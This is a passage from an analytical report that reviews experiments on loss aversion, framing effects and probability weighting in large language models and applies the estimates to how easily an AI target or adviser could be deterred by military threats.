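For seven of the nine models, a gain of between £5.13 and £5.63 balances a loss of £5. The next amount above £5 on the researchers' list was £6, so a model that followed expected value and refused ties would have made much the same choices. The models' handling of ties also helps explain why prospect theory fitted so well. The expected-value formula predicts an even split between gambling and refusing on a tie, but most models usually took the sure option. A λ slightly above 1 predicts a refusal when the possible gain equals the possible loss. Prospect theory's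 good fit here is therefore weak evidence that the models weigh losses as people do.

In a second task, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano decided whether to buy a share that was equally likely to rise by one percentage or fall by another. When each question came in a separate prompt, both models followed expected value almost perfectly and never bought when the possible rise equaled the possible fall. Marks and Vollberg decline to interpret λ here because any value slightly above 1 would produce the same answers.

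Llama 4 Maverick has the highest λ, but none of the five formulas describes its choices well. The four formulas based on money all did worse than simply predicting its overall rate of gambling, and the one based on feelings reached an R² of only 0.11. The model took 32% of gambles with the higher expected value and 23% of those with the lower, so it mostly chose the sure option regardless of the amounts. The money formulas have no constant like b to account for a general reluctance to gamble, but raising λ can make them predict refusals. GPT-4o mini, which has the lowest λ, also fits poorly. The highest and lowest estimates are therefore the least reliable, and the researchers give no confidence intervals for these estimates.

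The researchers also varied what Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 nano could see when they chose, and fitted a simpler version of prospect theory to all the choices. GPT-5 nano's λ stayed between 1.005 and 1.04. Kimi K2.5's was 1.07 when each question came in a separate prompt, 1.18 when the prompt included the model's earlier answers, and 1.28 when all the gambles came in one list. With the list, Kimi K2.5 passed up 18% of the gambles with the higher expected value and took fewer than 2% of those with the lower, which can't be explained by a habit of refusing gambles when the expected values are equal.

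A model's ratings of how bad losses would feel are not a reliable guide to its choices. Marks and Vollberg had the models rate how each win or loss would feel, from −50 to 50. When a model saw one outcome at a time, it generally rated gains more intensely than equal losses, the opposite of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash gave wins of £6 to £12 close to the maximum rating but rated losses of the same size only about halfway down the scale. This asymmetry largely disappeared in the models' choices. An analyst who relied on the ratings would expect the models to be harder to deter than their choices suggest.

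### Estimates further from 1

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025) report a higher estimate in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*. They presented gambles to a compressed version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and repeated each question 100 times. They estimated λ at 1.54, which they interpret as the model needing a gain about 1.5 times the loss to break even.

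Their other estimates contradict that interpretation. The fitted exponent is 1.06 for gains and 0.93 for losses, and the formula slightly reduces the weight of a 50% chance of losing. These figures imply that a possible loss of 100 balances a possible gain of about 83, and a possible loss of 20 balances a gain of about 20. The estimates therefore describe a model that is neutral about small losses and accepts unfavorable bets at larger stakes, despite its λ of 1.54.

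The estimate also rests on little data. The experiment included only one mixed gamble for each of seven stake sizes, and Corazzini and colleagues report no margin of error. When they then told the model to play as a man named Joseph or a woman named Kelly, λ fell from above 1 to 0.80 in both cases, and the fit for losses and mixed gambles was only modest.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, found that loss aversion (λ) declined across four OpenAI models. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each complete 30 sessions of 90 choices between a coin toss and a sure amount, and compared the results with those of 747 people. GPT-3.5 was more loss-averse than the people, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were similar to them, and GPT-4.1 had a λ at or below 1. The newer models' choices were also less random.

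The instructions probably contributed to this trend. Participants began with 500 points and were told to maximize their total, so the best strategy was to treat gains and losses equally. A newer model may simply be better at following that instruction. This matters to a threatener because a model that is loss-neutral only when told to maximize something might respond differently if its instructions were to avoid casualties or preserve an alliance.

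### Loss-averse, or repeating reports of loss aversion

Language models have almost certainly been trained on many accounts of loss aversion, so a λ above 1 might reflect those accounts rather than a general tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. *Mimicry without understanding* tests how easily such accounts influence the choices of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, with 100 separate runs of each model per condition.

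In one experiment, the prompt described an invented study of people who had faced the same $6 coin tosses. In one version the people were loss-averse, and about 60% refused to risk $5 to win $6. In the other they were gain-seeking, and 65% accepted an even chance of winning or losing $6. The invented study had either 10,583 participants or 43.

| Model | λ after the loss-averse report (large / small sample) | λ after the gain-seeking report (large / small sample) |
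|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.26 / 1.22 | 1.07 / 1.07 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.74 / 1.74 | 0.94 / 0.93 |

The number of participants made no significant difference. Qwen's scores are close to what it would get by copying the majority. In the loss-averse report, half the people accepted a possible loss of $3 and most refused one of $4. A model that switched at that point would score 1.75. In the gain-seeking report, the smallest possible loss that most people refused was $7, which gives a score of 0.93. GPT-4o's answers changed less, and mainly on whether to risk $5 to win $6.

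In another experiment, the prompt contained the abstract of a real research paper, and the models had to answer using only the information provided. One abstract reported an average human λ of 1.96 across 150 studies, one reported 1.31, and one argued for 1.07. (Eldad Yechiam, who co-wrote *Mimicry without understanding*, also co-wrote the paper that argues for 1.07.) GPT-4o's λ was 1.79 after the abstract with the highest figure and 1.04 after the one with the lowest. Qwen's varied much less, from 1.17 to 1.05. When GPT-4o received the full papers instead, its λ values were 1.52 and 1.08.

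The paper concludes that the models copy reported human behavior, even when it is described as a bias. Research on loss aversion could then be self-fulfilling, because models exposed to descriptions of the bias would display it.

But a model told to use only the supplied information has little information except how people behaved, so acting like them may be a reasonable way to follow the instruction. When GPT-4o received no paper, its λ was 1.09. The study describes this as a minor loss-aversion bias, but it is almost exactly the 1.1 that an expected-value chooser scores by refusing ties. If GPT-4o routinely repeated what it had read about loss aversion, its λ without a paper should have been closer to 2. Qwen was slightly gain-seeking without a paper.

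This reply is less convincing for the invented study, where the models were asked for their own decisions and were not restricted to the information supplied. A model might still have taken the report as a hint about the expected answer. When GPT-4o answered all the coin tosses together instead of one at a time, the report affected its choices only where the gain and the loss were equal, so copying people did not lower its expected value. The paper's conclusion is therefore too broad. The evidence suggests that a report in the prompt can make these two models loss-averse, but that they show little loss aversion without one.

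That influence could change whether a threat works. On a straight value curve, GPT-4o's λ of 1.09 gives a critical risk of 9.3% in the base example. After the model reads the abstract, its λ rises to 1.79 and the critical risk falls to 5.9%. A 7% chance of punishment would therefore deter the model only after it had read the abstract. If GPT-4o were advising a government, a background paper on how past leaders reacted to losses might alter its advice even if the facts of the dispute stayed the same.

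### From imaginary dollars to military losses

Seven models need a gain of £5.13 to £5.63 to balance a £5 loss. If their value curves are straight, their critical risks in the base example are between 9.0% and 9.8%, much closer to the 10% of an expected-value chooser than to the 4.7% implied by the human benchmark. If these models' choices over small sums carry over to the threat, a threatener probably could not rely on loss aversion to make a small risk sufficient to deter them.

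One obstacle to applying these values of λ to a threat is that the gambles differ. The experiments used even odds, and in Marks and Vollberg's mixed gambles the loss was seldom much more than twice the gain. In the base example, the loss is nine times the gain and the probabilities that matter are near 10%. Suppose two perfectly decisive models both have a λ of 1.05, but one has a straight value curve and the other has an exponent of 0.5. They would answer all of Marks and Vollberg's mixed gambles identically, because their break-even ratios, 1.05 and 1.10, are both smaller than the ratio between any two different amounts on the list. But their critical risks in the base example would be 9.6% and 24%. An analyst therefore also needs to know how the value curve bends at much larger losses and how the model treats small probabilities.

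The target must also regard the prize as a gain and the punishment as a loss. If it has already lost territory and sees every available outcome as a loss, λ cancels out of the comparison.

The analyst then has to express the military losses in the same units as the gains without counting loss aversion twice. If a destroyed base and a captured province are worth 90 and 10 by some neutral standard, such as replacement cost, it is correct to multiply the 90 by λ. But if the analyst gets the loss figure from the model's own choices between risking the base and gaining the province, that figure already includes any loss aversion. With a λ of 1.5, it would be 135. Multiplying by 1.5 again would give a critical risk of 4.7% instead of the correct 6.9%, and the analyst would overestimate how easy the model is to deter.

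It also matters whose losses they are. In these experiments, the models chose for themselves or for a named player, and nobody lost real money. A model advising a government chooses on behalf of others, and one that plays a general in a wargame takes on a role. The drop from 1.54 to 0.80 in Qwen2.5-32B suggests that even a minor change of role can affect λ. Military losses may also include deaths, and a model might refuse to trade lives for territory at any ratio. No finite λ can represent such a refusal, because with any finite λ a large enough gain outweighs the loss.

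A more direct test would replace the money with military outcomes. Researchers could offer a model an operation with an even chance of gaining or losing similar territory, vary the amounts, and compare the break-even ratio with the one for money. They could then lower the chance of failure to 10% and raise the loss to nine times the gain, as in the base example.

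## The reference point: the same choice described as a gain or a loss

A government that believes a disputed province already belongs to it sees holding back as a loss, so prospect theory predicts that it will accept a higher risk of punishment. A threatener therefore needs to know which reference point the target uses and whether describing the dispute differently can change it.

People can change their choice when the same options are described differently. Tversky and Kahneman showed this in 1981 with a problem about a disease that threatens to kill 600 people. In one version, the first program saves 200 of them for certain, and the second has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. In the other version, the first program lets 400 people die for certain, and the second has a one-in-three chance that nobody dies. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers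 from more than 2,000 people, includes both versions. On a six-point scale where higher numbers mean a stronger preference for the gamble, the average answer was 2.85 when the outcomes were described as lives saved and 3.84 when they were described as deaths.

### Seven stories with three options each

Payne looked for the same effect in five models: GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 with and without its thinking mode, and Gemini 1.5 Pro. He left out Gemini 2.5 Pro because it often declined to make the military decisions. He wrote new stories and offered three options instead of the classic two, so that the models would not have seen the problems in training.

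Three of the stories were civilian: a company merger, a career change and the last two minutes of a championship game. The other four were geopolitical: a naval crisis over disputed islands, a border dispute, a blocked trade route and a French translation of the border dispute. Each story had a gain version and a loss version, and each model answered each version 25 times. In the naval crisis, the model led State A and chose among these options:

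| Option | Purpose in the loss version | Purpose in the gain version | Points of territorial control |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEGOTIATE | "secure withdrawal from half the disputed waters" | "gain control of half the disputed waters" | 0.5 for certain |
| MATCH (send similar forces) | "defend our territorial claims" | "secure enhanced territorial control" | 50% chance of 1, otherwise 0 |
| ESCALATE (attack) | "expel State B and establish clear deterrence" | "establish overwhelming territorial control and regional deterrence" | 25% chance of 2, otherwise 0 |

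Each option has an expected value of 0.5 points, and the other six stories used the same numbers. Payne scored the safe option as 0, the middle one as 1 and the riskiest as 2. He measured the framing effect as the average score in the loss version minus the average in the gain version, so a positive number means the models took more risk when facing losses. The last column below averages his figures for the five models.

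| Story | Gain version: safe / middle / riskiest (%) | Loss version: safe / middle / riskiest (%) | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8 / 10.4 / 0.8 | 8.0 / 6.4 / 85.6 | +1.67 |
| Border dispute | 67.5 / 32.5 / 0 | 25.2 / 74.8 / 0 | +0.43 |
| Naval crisis | 54.6 / 45.4 / 0 | 24.2 / 75.0 / 0.8 | +0.32 |
| Border dispute in French | 40.0 / 56.7 / 3.3 | 24.8 / 68.8 / 6.4 | +0.19 |
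| Merger | 62.4 / 37.6 / 0 | 65.6 / 34.4 / 0 | −0.03 |
| Trade route | 82.1 / 17.9 / 0 | 88.0 / 12.0 / 0 | −0.04 |
| Career change | 41.6 / 52.0 / 4.8 | 87.2 / 12.0 / 0 | −0.51 |

(The career rows do not add up to 100 because a few answers were unreadable.)

In the naval crisis and the border dispute, the models were much more likely to send forces when the story described a loss. All five models shifted this way in both stories, but the shift was statistically significant for only three in the naval crisis and four in the border dispute.

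In English, the models chose ESCALATE only once in about 720 decisions. When their team was losing the championship, they usually chose the option with the same odds as ESCALATE, so they were not avoiding long odds in general. Payne suggests that the language of crises and diplomacy leads models to act like responsible statesmen.

In French, the models chose ESCALATE in 12 of 245 answers to the border dispute, compared with none in English. In the gain version, they also chose to send forces more often in French than in English, which left less room for a framing effect. This comparison uses only one translation of one story, so the cause could be the language or just the wording of that translation.

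Payne claims in his abstract that military stories produce far larger framing effects than civilian ones, but his figures contradict this. The effect in the championship game is about four times the effect in the border dispute, and the reversed effect in the career story is larger than any of the geopolitical effects. The results support the narrower claim that the two stories about armed confrontation moved all five models in the direction prospect theory predicts, while one civilian story produced a large effect, one produced almost none and one produced a reversed effect.

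### What else changes between the versions

A clean test of framing describes the same facts in two ways, but Payne's military stories also change who owns the territory. In the loss version of the border dispute, State B has occupied regions that "rightfully belong to State A." In the gain version, the regions are merely disputed, and State B's aggression gives State A a justification for expanding its authority. A model that gives weight to international law therefore has a reason to send troops in the loss version that it lacks in the gain version, whatever its attitude to losses.

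At least one answer used this reason. In a loss version, o3 called MATCH "legally defensible" as self-defense. It added that negotiating would give up half the area permanently and encourage State B to take more. The points in the prompt don't include these consequences, so the options had equal expected values only for a model that considered the points alone.

The championship story produced the largest effect in the study, but a coach who cares only about winning could make the same choices without any special attitude to losses. In the gain version the game is tied, so a certain half-point lead wins the title if the team can hold it, and the coach would play safe. In the loss version the team is 15 points behind, so preventing the other team from adding half a point to its lead is useless, and the coach has nothing to lose by gambling.

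A similar explanation may apply to the career story. The loss version describes layoffs and a dying industry, so a failed gamble leaves the person with poor prospects. The gain version mentions no such danger, so a failed gamble would do the person less harm.

Payne reasonably treats the reversal in the career story as evidence that the models were not reciting a rule from the research literature, such as "gamble when you are losing." But the reversal is also evidence against the idea that gains and losses drove the choices, since a model with a human-like value curve should take more risk in every loss version.

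### When the story is removed

Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 the same gambles in mathematical notation, with no story. His summary of the design lists 400 of these decisions, but the results cover 800. When the models were free to call the options equal, o3 did so in all 200 answers and GPT-4o in 196 of 200. When they had to choose, both took the sure option in every valid answer. Whether a gamble was written as a gain or a loss made no difference, and Payne concludes that framing effects come from language.

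The prompts made any other result almost impossible. They defined the value of an outcome as

Δ = final position − starting position

V(Δ) = Δ

and asked for the action with the highest expected V. This is a straight value curve with no loss aversion. A loss version started at a position such as −3 and a gain version at 0, but subtracting the starting position removes that difference. The prompt also gave a reference point, R = 0, which the calculation never used. The only correct answer in both versions was a tie, and o3 remarked in its working that a linear value function makes the decision-maker risk-neutral.

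The experiment therefore shows that both models can follow a formula and that they break ties toward certainty, as most models did in Marks and Vollberg's coin-toss experiments. A fairer version would leave out V and ask which option the model prefers. For example, a model starting at −3 could choose between a sure −2.5 and an even chance of −2 or −3.

### Framing effects with the facts held fixed

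The effect remains after the design is corrected, at least in models that answer directly. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) uses four short scenarios, each with a gain version and a loss version that share the same facts. In one, a storm threatens 600 pieces of municipal equipment. The safe option is described as keeping 200 of them for certain in the gain version and as losing 400 for certain in the loss version.

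All six models chose the safe option less often in the loss versions. The gap ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4o, one of the models in Payne's study, chose the safe option every time in the gain versions and 59% of the time in the loss versions.

Wording strongly affected these gaps. When the researchers paraphrased their scenarios without changing the numbers or the frame, one model's gap moved by 50 points. The two versions of the disease scenario may also differ in meaning, because one mentions only the people saved while the other states that 400 will die.

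In another part of the experiment, the models could read up to four cards with details such as cost, timing and the worst case. With four cards, GPT-4o's gap fell from 41 points to 6, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble, so the smaller gaps may reflect those reasons rather than less sensitivity to wording. A longer briefing would therefore not reliably stop the way staff describe a dispute from affecting a model's advice.

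### Why reasoning helped with lotteries but not with stories

Payne did not find that reasoning models were less affected by framing. In the naval crisis, Claude Sonnet 4 had a framing effect of 0.44 without its thinking mode and 0.40 with it. In the border dispute, the effect was 0.64 without thinking and 0.56 with it. In Ge and colleagues' plain lotteries, however, reasoning models gave nearly the same answers for gains and losses, while conversational models did not.

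Part of this disagreement could be chance. With 25 answers per version, two models' framing effects could differ by up to about 0.4 through random variation alone, so Payne's experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for reasoning. But Payne's experiment found clear framing effects in the reasoning models, while the lotteries showed almost none.

One possible explanation is that all three of Payne's options had the same expected value, so even a minor detail of the story could decide the answer. The lotteries had different expected values, so a model that did the arithmetic found a best option in either frame. According to Payne, o3 calculated the expected values correctly in about 85% of its military answers, and its choices still shifted. In one loss version it noted the tie, wrote that "the differentiator is downside risk vs. strategic signalling," and chose MATCH. In a gain version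 it found the same tie and chose to negotiate because that option carried the least risk.

A second explanation is that a story gives a model reasons that would outweigh the arithmetic even if one option were clearly better. A third explanation is the change in ownership, which would affect careful and careless reasoners equally.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's results help narrow these down because it was tested in two of the experiments. It was among the reasoning models that gave steady answers to the lotteries. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested it and six other models on everyday decisions about health, money, careers and legal disputes. In one example, a user was considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The prompt gave either a 60% chance of a positive outcome or a 40% chance of no positive outcome, and the model answered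 "yes," "no" or "uncertain." Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its answer between the two wordings 32.6% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 33.4% of the time.

The facts were the same in both wordings, so a change of ownership can't be the whole explanation for framing effects in reasoning models. The answers to these questions couldn't be calculated, because the prompts didn't say how much the user would gain or lose. This fits the first explanation, but the questions were also small stories, which fits the second.

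*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) added emotional narratives to decisions that a stated rule should settle. The narratives did not significantly change the decisions of two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. This suggests that a story has little influence on such models when the correct answer is clear. But the narratives appealed to emotion rather than describing gains and losses, and the margin of error for the two models together was about plus or minus 8 percentage points.

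Framing can have little effect on a model's choices even when the options have equal expected value. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave a decision model called Jev a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble with the same expected value. Jev chose the certain outcome in all 500 gain-frame answers and in 485 of 500 loss-frame answers. In an edited version of the problem, it chose the certain outcome every time in both frames. The frame did change the probabilities Jev assigned to the two options, but its preference for certainty was strong enough that its choices rarely changed.

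These results favor the first explanation, that reasoning protects a model from framing when the problem includes something to calculate. No experiment has yet varied the tie, the story and the ownership separately with the same models.

Such an experiment could describe the same crisis in two ways. State A held ten districts before the crisis, and State B's troops now occupy two of them. In the gain wording, talks will recover one district for certain, while sending troops has a 50% chance of recovering both and otherwise recovers neither. In the loss wording, talks will leave one district lost for certain, while sending troops has a 50% chance of leaving none lost and otherwise leaves both lost. Researchers would then vary the chance of success and record the chance at which each model switches from talks to troops, with its reasoning on and off. They would repeat the test with points in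 place of districts.

| Explanation | Expected result for a reasoning model |
|---|---|
| Wording only breaks ties | The wordings differ at 50%, but at 45% the model chooses talks in both, and at 55% it chooses troops in both |
| The reference point changes how the model values outcomes | The model switches at a lower chance of success in the loss wording, with districts and with points |
| The story supplies the reasons | The switching point differs between wordings with districts but not with points |
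| Ownership caused Payne's result | The wordings hardly differ until the gain version calls the two districts merely disputed |

A model with the human exponent of 0.88 that took probabilities at face value would switch at a 54% chance of success in the gain wording and 46% in the loss wording. Researchers would need to vary the chance in steps of a few percentage points to detect that difference. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) compares abstract gambles with detailed real-world choices, such as whether to plant an experimental crop, but that comparison varies the amount of detail rather than the description of gains and losses.

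### Raising the reference point in the base example

A changed reference point can alter how large a threat has to be. Take a target with the standard human values, an exponent of 0.88 and a λ of 2.25, that takes probabilities at face value. If its reference point is 0, refraining is worth 0, success is a gain of 10 and punishment is a loss of 90. Acting and refraining are equally good when

(1 − p) × 10^0.88 − p × 2.25 × 90^0.88 = 0

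The two values are 7.59 and 118.0, so the critical risk is 7.59 / (7.59 + 118.0), or 6.0%.

Now suppose the target believes the prize already belongs to it. Its reference point rises by 10 while the outcomes stay the same. Refraining becomes a loss of 10, success only restores what the target considers its own and counts as 0, and punishment becomes a loss of 100. The two options are equally good when

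−p × λ × 100^0.88 = −λ × 10^0.88

Every term that remains contains λ, so it cancels:

p* = (10 / 100)^0.88 = 13.2%

The critical risk has more than doubled. An 11% chance of punishment would deter the first target but not the second, although both would end up with the same territory in every case.

The critical risk rises partly because loss aversion no longer helps the threatener. With a straight value curve and a λ of 2.25, this would raise the critical risk from 4.7% to 10%, the same as for a target that chooses by expected value. The rest of the increase comes from the curvature of the value curve, which makes a loss of 100 feel less than ten times as bad as a loss of 10.

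A reference point can also lie partway between the two, or above both:

| Reference point | Refraining / success / punishment | Critical risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / +10 / −90 | 6.0% |
| 5 | −5 / +5 / −95 | 10.5% |
| 10 | −10 / 0 / −100 | 13.2% |
| 20 | −20 / −10 / −110 | 11.6% |

Even a target that only half regards the prize as its own is much harder to deter. A target that can recover its whole loss by acting is the hardest to deter. If success would still leave it 10 short of a full recovery, the critical risk falls slightly.

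This gives a reason to expect compellence to be harder than deterrence. If a threatener demands that the target give up something it already holds, complying means a sure loss, which puts the target in the third row of the table. A deadline can have a similar effect in a simulated nuclear crisis if a player who holds back until the last turn is sure to lose.

The same calculation gives much smaller changes for language models when it uses estimates from their choices over money. With the exponents and λ that Corazzini and colleagues fitted to Qwen2.5-32B, and probabilities taken at face value, raising the reference point increases the critical risk from 10.1% to 11.7%. For a model with a straight value curve and a λ of 1.05, it rises from 9.6% to 10%.

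These small changes are compatible with the large shifts in Payne's stories, because his two options had the same expected value. Suppose a model chose MATCH in 45% of its answers to the gain version and 75% of its answers to the loss version. Under the logistic choice rule, the log odds rise by 1.3, as they would if MATCH were worth 1.3/β more points. If β is 100, the loss wording adds only 0.013 points, and lowering the chance of success from 50% to 48.7% would cancel it. If β is 2, it adds 0.65 points, more than negotiation offers in total. Payne's percentages are consistent with either value of β, so they can't be used to work out how much more risk a model would accept when it regards refraining as a loss.

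The chance of punishment can also be described in two ways without changing the reference point. A 20% chance of being punished is an 80% chance of getting away with it. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, loss wording usually made the advice more cautious, most often by changing "uncertain" to "no." Loss wording has the opposite effect in the disease problem, where it presents the safe option as a certain loss. In Zhang and colleagues' questions, it only draws attention to the chance that the risky action will fail.

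The wording made less difference as success became more likely. On a scale from 1 to 5, it raised the models' ratings of the risk by an average of 0.54 when the chance of success was 20% and by 0.11 when it was 80%. A target in the base example would usually have a chance above 80% of escaping punishment, so the wording may affect its advisers even less.

Stating both probabilities makes the advice steadier. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it reduced the share of answers that changed with the wording from 34.2% to 6.7%, about as often as the models gave different answers to the same prompt. Telling them to ignore the wording was less effective, with 22.8% of answers still changing.

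## Small probabilities and very large losses

A catastrophic threat combines a small chance of punishment with an enormous loss. A target that chooses by expected value treats a 1% chance of losing 9,000 as equal to a 10% chance of losing 900, because the loss is ten times as large but the probability is one-tenth as large. A target that gives too much or too little weight to small probabilities or very large losses may be deterred much more by one of these threats than by the other.

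### How much a 1% risk counts

Under the 1992 human estimate for losses, γ is 0.69. For a 1% chance, 0.01^0.69 is 0.0417 and 0.99^0.69 is 0.993. Their sum, raised to the power 1/0.69, is 1.051, so the weight is 0.0417 / 1.051, or about 4%. Rarer losses gain even more weight in proportion:

| Stated chance of a loss | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.84% |
| 1% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 77% |

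In the base example, a target with the human value curve and a λ of 2.25 had a critical risk of 6.0% when it took probabilities at face value. If it also weights probabilities as people do, its critical risk falls to 1.7%. Weighting matters more here than loss aversion. Weighting alone lowers the critical risk from 10% to 3.7%, while a λ of 2.25 alone lowers it to 4.7%. A 2% risk would deter a person with all three traits but not a model that follows expected value.

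### Estimates from 2024

In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) tried to measure probability weighting in nine models. They offered each gamble alongside seven sure amounts and recorded which amounts the model would accept instead. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo answered consistently enough to analyze. Neither distorted the probabilities of gains. With losses, GPT-4 Turbo gave small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, more strongly than people do.

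Both results call for some caution. The sample question in the paper states the gamble's expected value, so a model could answer well without weighing the probabilities itself. GPT-4 Turbo's answers about losses were also erratic, and its choices sometimes contradicted its stated strategy.

Erratic answers can look like probability weighting. The sample question offers a gamble between losing $50 and losing $100, and the middle sure amount is a loss of $62.01. Suppose a model ignored the odds and always switched between the gamble and the sure loss at that amount. On a straight value curve, this would imply a weight of 24% on the larger loss, whether its stated chance was 10% or 90%. The model would seem to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, as people do.

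In *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024) asked three models at which row in a list of 14 choices they would switch from option A to option B. In the first list, option A had a 30% chance of paying 20 and otherwise paid 5. Option B had a 10% chance of paying a prize that rose from 34 to 850, and otherwise paid 2. B has the higher expected value once the prize exceeds 77. A model that exaggerates the 10% chance switches sooner, and a risk-averse model switches later. A second list, in which the larger payoffs have probabilities of 70% and 90%, helps separate these effects because both tendencies delay the switch in that list.

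The researchers used a different weighting formula:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α)

Here an α below 1 means that a model gives too much weight to small probabilities. The weights in the table follow from each model's average α over 300 runs.

| Chooser | α | Weight of a 10% chance | Weight of a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.18 | 6.9% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.88 | 12.5% | 2.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 15.2% | 4.1% |
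| People | 0.69 | 16.9% | 5.7% |

(The human α happens to equal the 1992 γ for losses, but the two numbers belong to different formulas.)

The lists contained no probability below 10%, so the last column extends the formula beyond the data. The highest model weight is about twice the lowest at 10% and about 18 times the lowest at 1%. The first two lists contained only gains. The third introduced losses but used even odds and a maximum loss of $10, so the experiment did not test how the models treat a small chance of a loss.

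The estimates were also unstable. When the prompt described a person's age, sex, education, marital status and home area, GPT-4 Turbo's α fell to 0.85 and Gemini's rose to 1.22, so each crossed 1 in the opposite direction. GPT-4 Turbo therefore seemed to underweight small chances of a gain in one version of this experiment, overweight them in another, and weight them accurately in the experiment by Ross and colleagues.

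### Later estimates

The more recent figures seem to agree more closely. In the fits by Ge and colleagues, most of the commercial models had a γ close to the human value. GPT-5.1's γ was 0.81, which means that a 1% chance counts as 2.4%. GPT-4.1's γ was much higher and would make a 10% chance count as less than 1%, but the formula fitted its choices poorly.

This agreement is little evidence of how the models treat small probabilities, because a different σ can offset a different γ. The fits for GPT-5.1 and Olmo-3-32B-Think, an open-weight reasoning model, predict the same choices in all three lottery pairs, but a 1% chance counts as 2.4% in the GPT-5.1 fit and 0.5% in the Olmo fit. The lowest probability in the lotteries was again 10%, so the models' choices can't show which figure is closer to the truth. When the lotteries were presented as records of past payoffs, GPT-5.1's γ rose to 0.99,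 although its choices changed little.

Corazzini and colleagues estimated the weighting of gains and losses separately for Qwen2.5-32B. The model weighted the probabilities of gains almost exactly as stated (γ was 1.001) but had a γ of 0.80 for losses, which makes a 1% chance of a loss count as 2.5%. Including this weighting lowers the model's critical risk in the base example from 10.1% to 6.6%. GPT-4 Turbo showed the same contrast between gains and losses. If the contrast is real, it favors whoever makes the threat, because these models would overweight a small chance of punishment but not a small chance of a prize. But each estimate for losses comes from a single model and may partly reflect erratic answers.

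The small reasoning model that Tak and colleagues tested, Qwen3-4B, weighed probabilities at close to their stated values. Marks and Vollberg tested newer and larger models, but only with coin tosses, which can't show how a model treats rare outcomes. So reasoning models may take stated probabilities of 10% or more roughly at face value, but this evidence doesn't establish how they treat a probability of 1%.

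### Rare punishments in repeated choices

A target may also learn how likely punishment is by acting and seeing what happens. *Mimicry without understanding* cites earlier research in which language models, like people, gave rare events too much weight when they read the odds and too little when they learned the odds from experience.

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, tested learning from experience with a task that closely resembles the base example. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash chose 100 times in a row between a sure 0 and a gamble that paid 1 with probability 90% and lost 10 with probability 10%. They were not told the odds, but after every choice they saw what both options had paid. The 10% chance of loss is just above the critical risk of 1/11, or 9.1%, so a target that knew the odds and followed expected value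 would refrain. The models gambled in 74% to 90% of rounds, depending on the model and how it received its history, compared with 71% for people.

In another task, the models chose between a sure 0 and a gamble that lost 1 with probability 90% and won 10 with probability 10%. The gamble was slightly better on average, but they took it in only 14% to 49% of rounds, so a taste for gambling doesn't explain the earlier result. In both tasks, the models chose as if the rare outcome hardly mattered.

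After a loss of 10, the models mostly avoided the gamble in the next round, but one round later the effect had almost gone. The rule "choose whatever paid more last time" matched 81% to 98% of the models' choices in the first task and 67% of people's. It matched the models well even when each prompt contained the full history, from which they could have calculated the averages.

A target that followed this rule exactly would act after every round in which acting went unpunished. If the threatener punished 30% of the time, the target would act in about 70% of rounds, even though 30% is three times the critical risk in the base example. The threatener could deter the target in most rounds only by punishing most of the time. A real target might behave differently after holding back, because it usually doesn't find out whether it would have been punished.

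Horowitz and Plonsky tested two small conversational models from 2024. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 later handled records of past payoffs much better, and their choices differed only slightly from those they made when the options were described to them. However, they read the records all at once instead of choosing repeatedly. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) bases its more favorable conclusion on tasks that include the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players learn the payoffs of several decks of cards by drawing from them.

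Catastrophes are harder to judge, because the record may contain none. If the risk of a nuclear war were 1% a year, there would still be a 45% chance of 80 years without one. A model that estimated the risk only from such a record would put it at zero.

### What the money lotteries leave untested

The lotteries in Ge et al., Jia et al. and Horowitz et al. contain no probability below 10%, and their largest loss is 5,000 units of imaginary money. Applying the results to a 1% risk of nuclear war means extending the formulas to both a lower probability and a far larger loss than these studies tested.

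The outcomes also differ in kind. Someone who loses $5,000 can earn it back and will face other choices later, whereas the destruction of a state ends the game. A bare lottery also omits the descriptions of the situation and the options, whose wording affected the choices in Payne's experiments. A model might weigh a 1% chance of losing $9,000 by arithmetic but refuse any option that mentions the destruction of a city. This would look like extreme risk aversion, but the model would refuse whether the probability was 1% or 0.001%.

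Researchers could test whether a model's choices in money lotteries are a reasonable guide to how it handles small risks of catastrophe. They would first find a monetary loss that the model treats as equivalent to a catastrophe when each has a 10% chance of happening, then lower both probabilities to 1% and then to 0.1%. The lotteries would be a reasonable guide if the model still treated the two as equivalent, but not if only the catastrophe kept its deterrent effect.

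### When the loss is ten times larger

The human value curve flattens as losses grow, which is called diminishing sensitivity. With an exponent of 0.88, a loss ten times as large counts about 7.6 times as much (10^0.88), and one a hundred times as large counts about 58 times as much.

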